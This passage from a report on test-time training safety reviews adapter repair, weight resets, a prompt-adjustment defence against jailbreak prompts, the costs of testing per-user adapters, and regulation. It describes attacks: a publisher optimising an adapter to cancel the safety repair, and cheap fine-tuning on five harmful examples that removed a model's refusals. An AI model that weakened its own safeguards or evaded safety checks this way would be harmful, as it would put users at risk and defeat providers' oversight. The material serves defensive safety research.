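If an adapter fails the test, the provider can discard it or try to repair it. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) introduce Neural Weight Translation, a method for repairing adapters whose training data are unavailable. They trained pairs of adapters for eight subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned only the subject, and the other learned the subject and safety data. A separate network learned to convert the weights of the subject-only adapter into those of the safety-trained one.

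The method combines two such networks, or translators. The cautious one makes small changes and preserves the adapter's expertise, but leaves more harmful answers. The aggressive one makes large changes and often damages the expertise, because it makes adapters for different subjects almost identical. A third network looks at statistics of each matrix $W$ and chooses a number $g$ between 0 and 1 to mix them:

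$$W' = (1 - g)\, T_{\text{cautious}}(W) + g\, T_{\text{aggressive}}(W)$$

Across seven base models, repair lowered the average harmful compliance rate from about 70% to 13%. On harmless questions, the repaired adapters' answers were about 88% similar to those of the unrepaired adapters. In one comparison, mixing safety data into the original training lowered the harmful compliance rate to 2.0%, compared with 10.5% for repair, so repair is a second choice for a provider that controls the training.

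Simpler repairs apply one fixed correction to every adapter. Arazzi and colleagues found that the corrections for different subjects were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, so the change that makes a medical adapter safe is little help in fixing a legal one. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices needed the largest corrections. Guo and colleagues' measurements also pointed to this type of matrix.

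The repair was less effective on 14 adapters downloaded from a public collection, where the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. The change for individual adapters ranged from a fall of 47 percentage points to a rise of 6. A publisher who has a copy of the translator can also defeat the repair. The model answered 2.5% of harmful requests with a normally repaired adapter, and 85.0% when the publisher had optimised the adapter to cancel the repair.

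The base models in these experiments had no safety training, so the repair added refusals that neither the model nor the adapter had before. The repair may work differently on a safety-trained model after an update has weakened its refusals. There, a provider can restore the refusals by removing the adapter, so repair is useful only if the provider wants to keep what the adapter learned.

### Going back to the original weights

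Antonelli and colleagues describe resetting the model after every answer as standard practice in test-time training. If the software restores every changed parameter, the next answer comes from the model that the developer tested. Because the reset also removes harmful updates that nobody has recognised as harmful, it is the most dependable safeguard against such updates persisting.

Resetting the weights doesn't undo an answer the model has already given. By then, the user may have read the harmful instructions, or an agent may have run the code. To stop a harmful answer, the provider has to run a detector between the update and the reply, or check the reply before sending it. A reset also doesn't remove the answer from an agent's notes or from the training data for the next self-edit, where it can influence the model again.

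Resetting after every answer also erases anything the model was meant to remember. A provider that wants to keep those memories could instead save each version that passes its tests and return to the latest saved version when a new one fails. This limits the damage from a bad update to the time between two tests. It doesn't help much against a gradual decline, because each version may be only slightly worse than the one before. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

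### Updates that make answers safer

Changes during use can also strengthen safety. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the vectors that represent a prompt's words before the model answers again. This method also uses gradient descent during use, but it isn't test-time training in the sense used here because the model's weights stay fixed.

The model first writes an answer, and OpenAI's moderation service scores it for 13 kinds of harm. If the highest score is at least 0.1, the method adds small random changes $U_i$ to the prompt vectors $X$, generates an answer for each and scores those too. With $\Phi$ for the highest harm score and $\mu$ for the size of the changes, the estimated gradient is

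$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu} \, U_i$$

If one change lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4 and another raises it to 0.7, the step moves the prompt towards the first and away from the second. Trying eight changes per step was enough. Each new vector is still closest to its original word, so the prompt reads the same.

On 2,000 prompts written to get around refusals, the number of flagged answers fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B. Llama needed about one step and 12 seconds per adjusted prompt. Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to produce harmful answers by reversing the method, but failed. They attribute the failure to safety training, which makes most small changes to a prompt lead to another refusal.

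The same moderation service guided the adjustments and counted the flagged answers, so an independent judge might still find harmful answers despite the count of zero. A provider with access to the service could instead block flagged answers, though adjusting the prompt gives the user a reply.

Saglam and Kalogerias say the method amplifies existing safety training but can't fully replace it. They suggest that Gemma's safety training may be too thin, or its prompt vectors too small, for the method to produce a safe answer. A model may have the same problem after a weight update weakens its refusals. Applying the method to models after test-time training could test this.

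### Testing a million adapters

A developer normally tests one model before release. If a million users each have their own adapter, the developer has a million models to test, and each may change again the next day.

Adapters take up a manageable amount of storage. Each of Arazzi and colleagues' adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changes 196 matrices at rank 32 and has about 81 million parameters, which take up 161 megabytes at two bytes each. A million adapters would take up 161 terabytes, compared with about 15 petabytes for a million full copies of the model.

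The amount of compute needed for testing depends on the test. The estimates below assume that an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and generates 10,000 tokens per second when it writes many answers at once. The detector reads 200 short items of 100 tokens each. The refusal test uses 50 requests with ten answers each, as in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments. Each answer has 150 tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter judge model reads 400 tokens per answer, including the judge's instructions.

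| Task | Chip time per adapter | Chip time per million adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity detector | 0.8 seconds | 210 hours |
| Writing 500 answers | 7.5 seconds | 2,100 hours |
| Judging 500 answers | 70 seconds | 19,400 hours |

At $3 per chip-hour, running the refusal test on all million adapters would cost about $65,000, or 6.5 cents each, mostly for the judge. A large provider could afford one round, but daily rounds would cost about $24 million a year, and the test measures only refusals. If the model takes new gradient steps for every reply, the provider would have to generate 500 test answers to check each real one, so only a check as fast as the perplexity detector is practical.

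False alarms are a bigger problem than computing time. Suppose 1,000 out of a million adapters are unsafe, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It would flag almost 20,000 safe adapters, so about 95% of the alarms would be false. The provider could run the full refusal test on just the flagged adapters for about $1,400.

Random samples can reveal common faults with less testing. If one adapter in a thousand has a fault, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty adapter. The provider would then know that its update procedure can go wrong, but would still have to find the other faulty adapters.

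### Current services and rules

Some released models already change weights during use. According to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 series use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with fast weights. Updates to these fast weights are among the less worrying kinds, because the weights start empty for each sequence and are already active during safety training. Cursor's regular updates to Composer are more persistent, but all its users share each checkpoint, so the company can test one model at a time.

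Commercial fine-tuning services give users more control. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, lets customers train LoRA adapters and choose the learning rate, rank and number of steps. Antonelli and colleagues used it because they knew of no commercial service made specifically for test-time training. For less than two dollars, they trained gpt-oss-120b on five harmful examples, after which it fulfilled every request in their test at least once in ten attempts. Any checks the service had at the time evidently didn't stop this.

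Rules for products that change after approval are most developed in medicine. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that allows planned updates to medical software if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change that the provider specified and documented in the initial assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

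Such rules fit an adapter trained on a known product manual fairly well. With test-time training on a user's own text, a provider can specify how many steps to run, which parameters may change and when to reset them, but it can't know the resulting weights in advance. A plan for these updates would therefore have to include tests after each one and specify beforehand what happens when a test fails.
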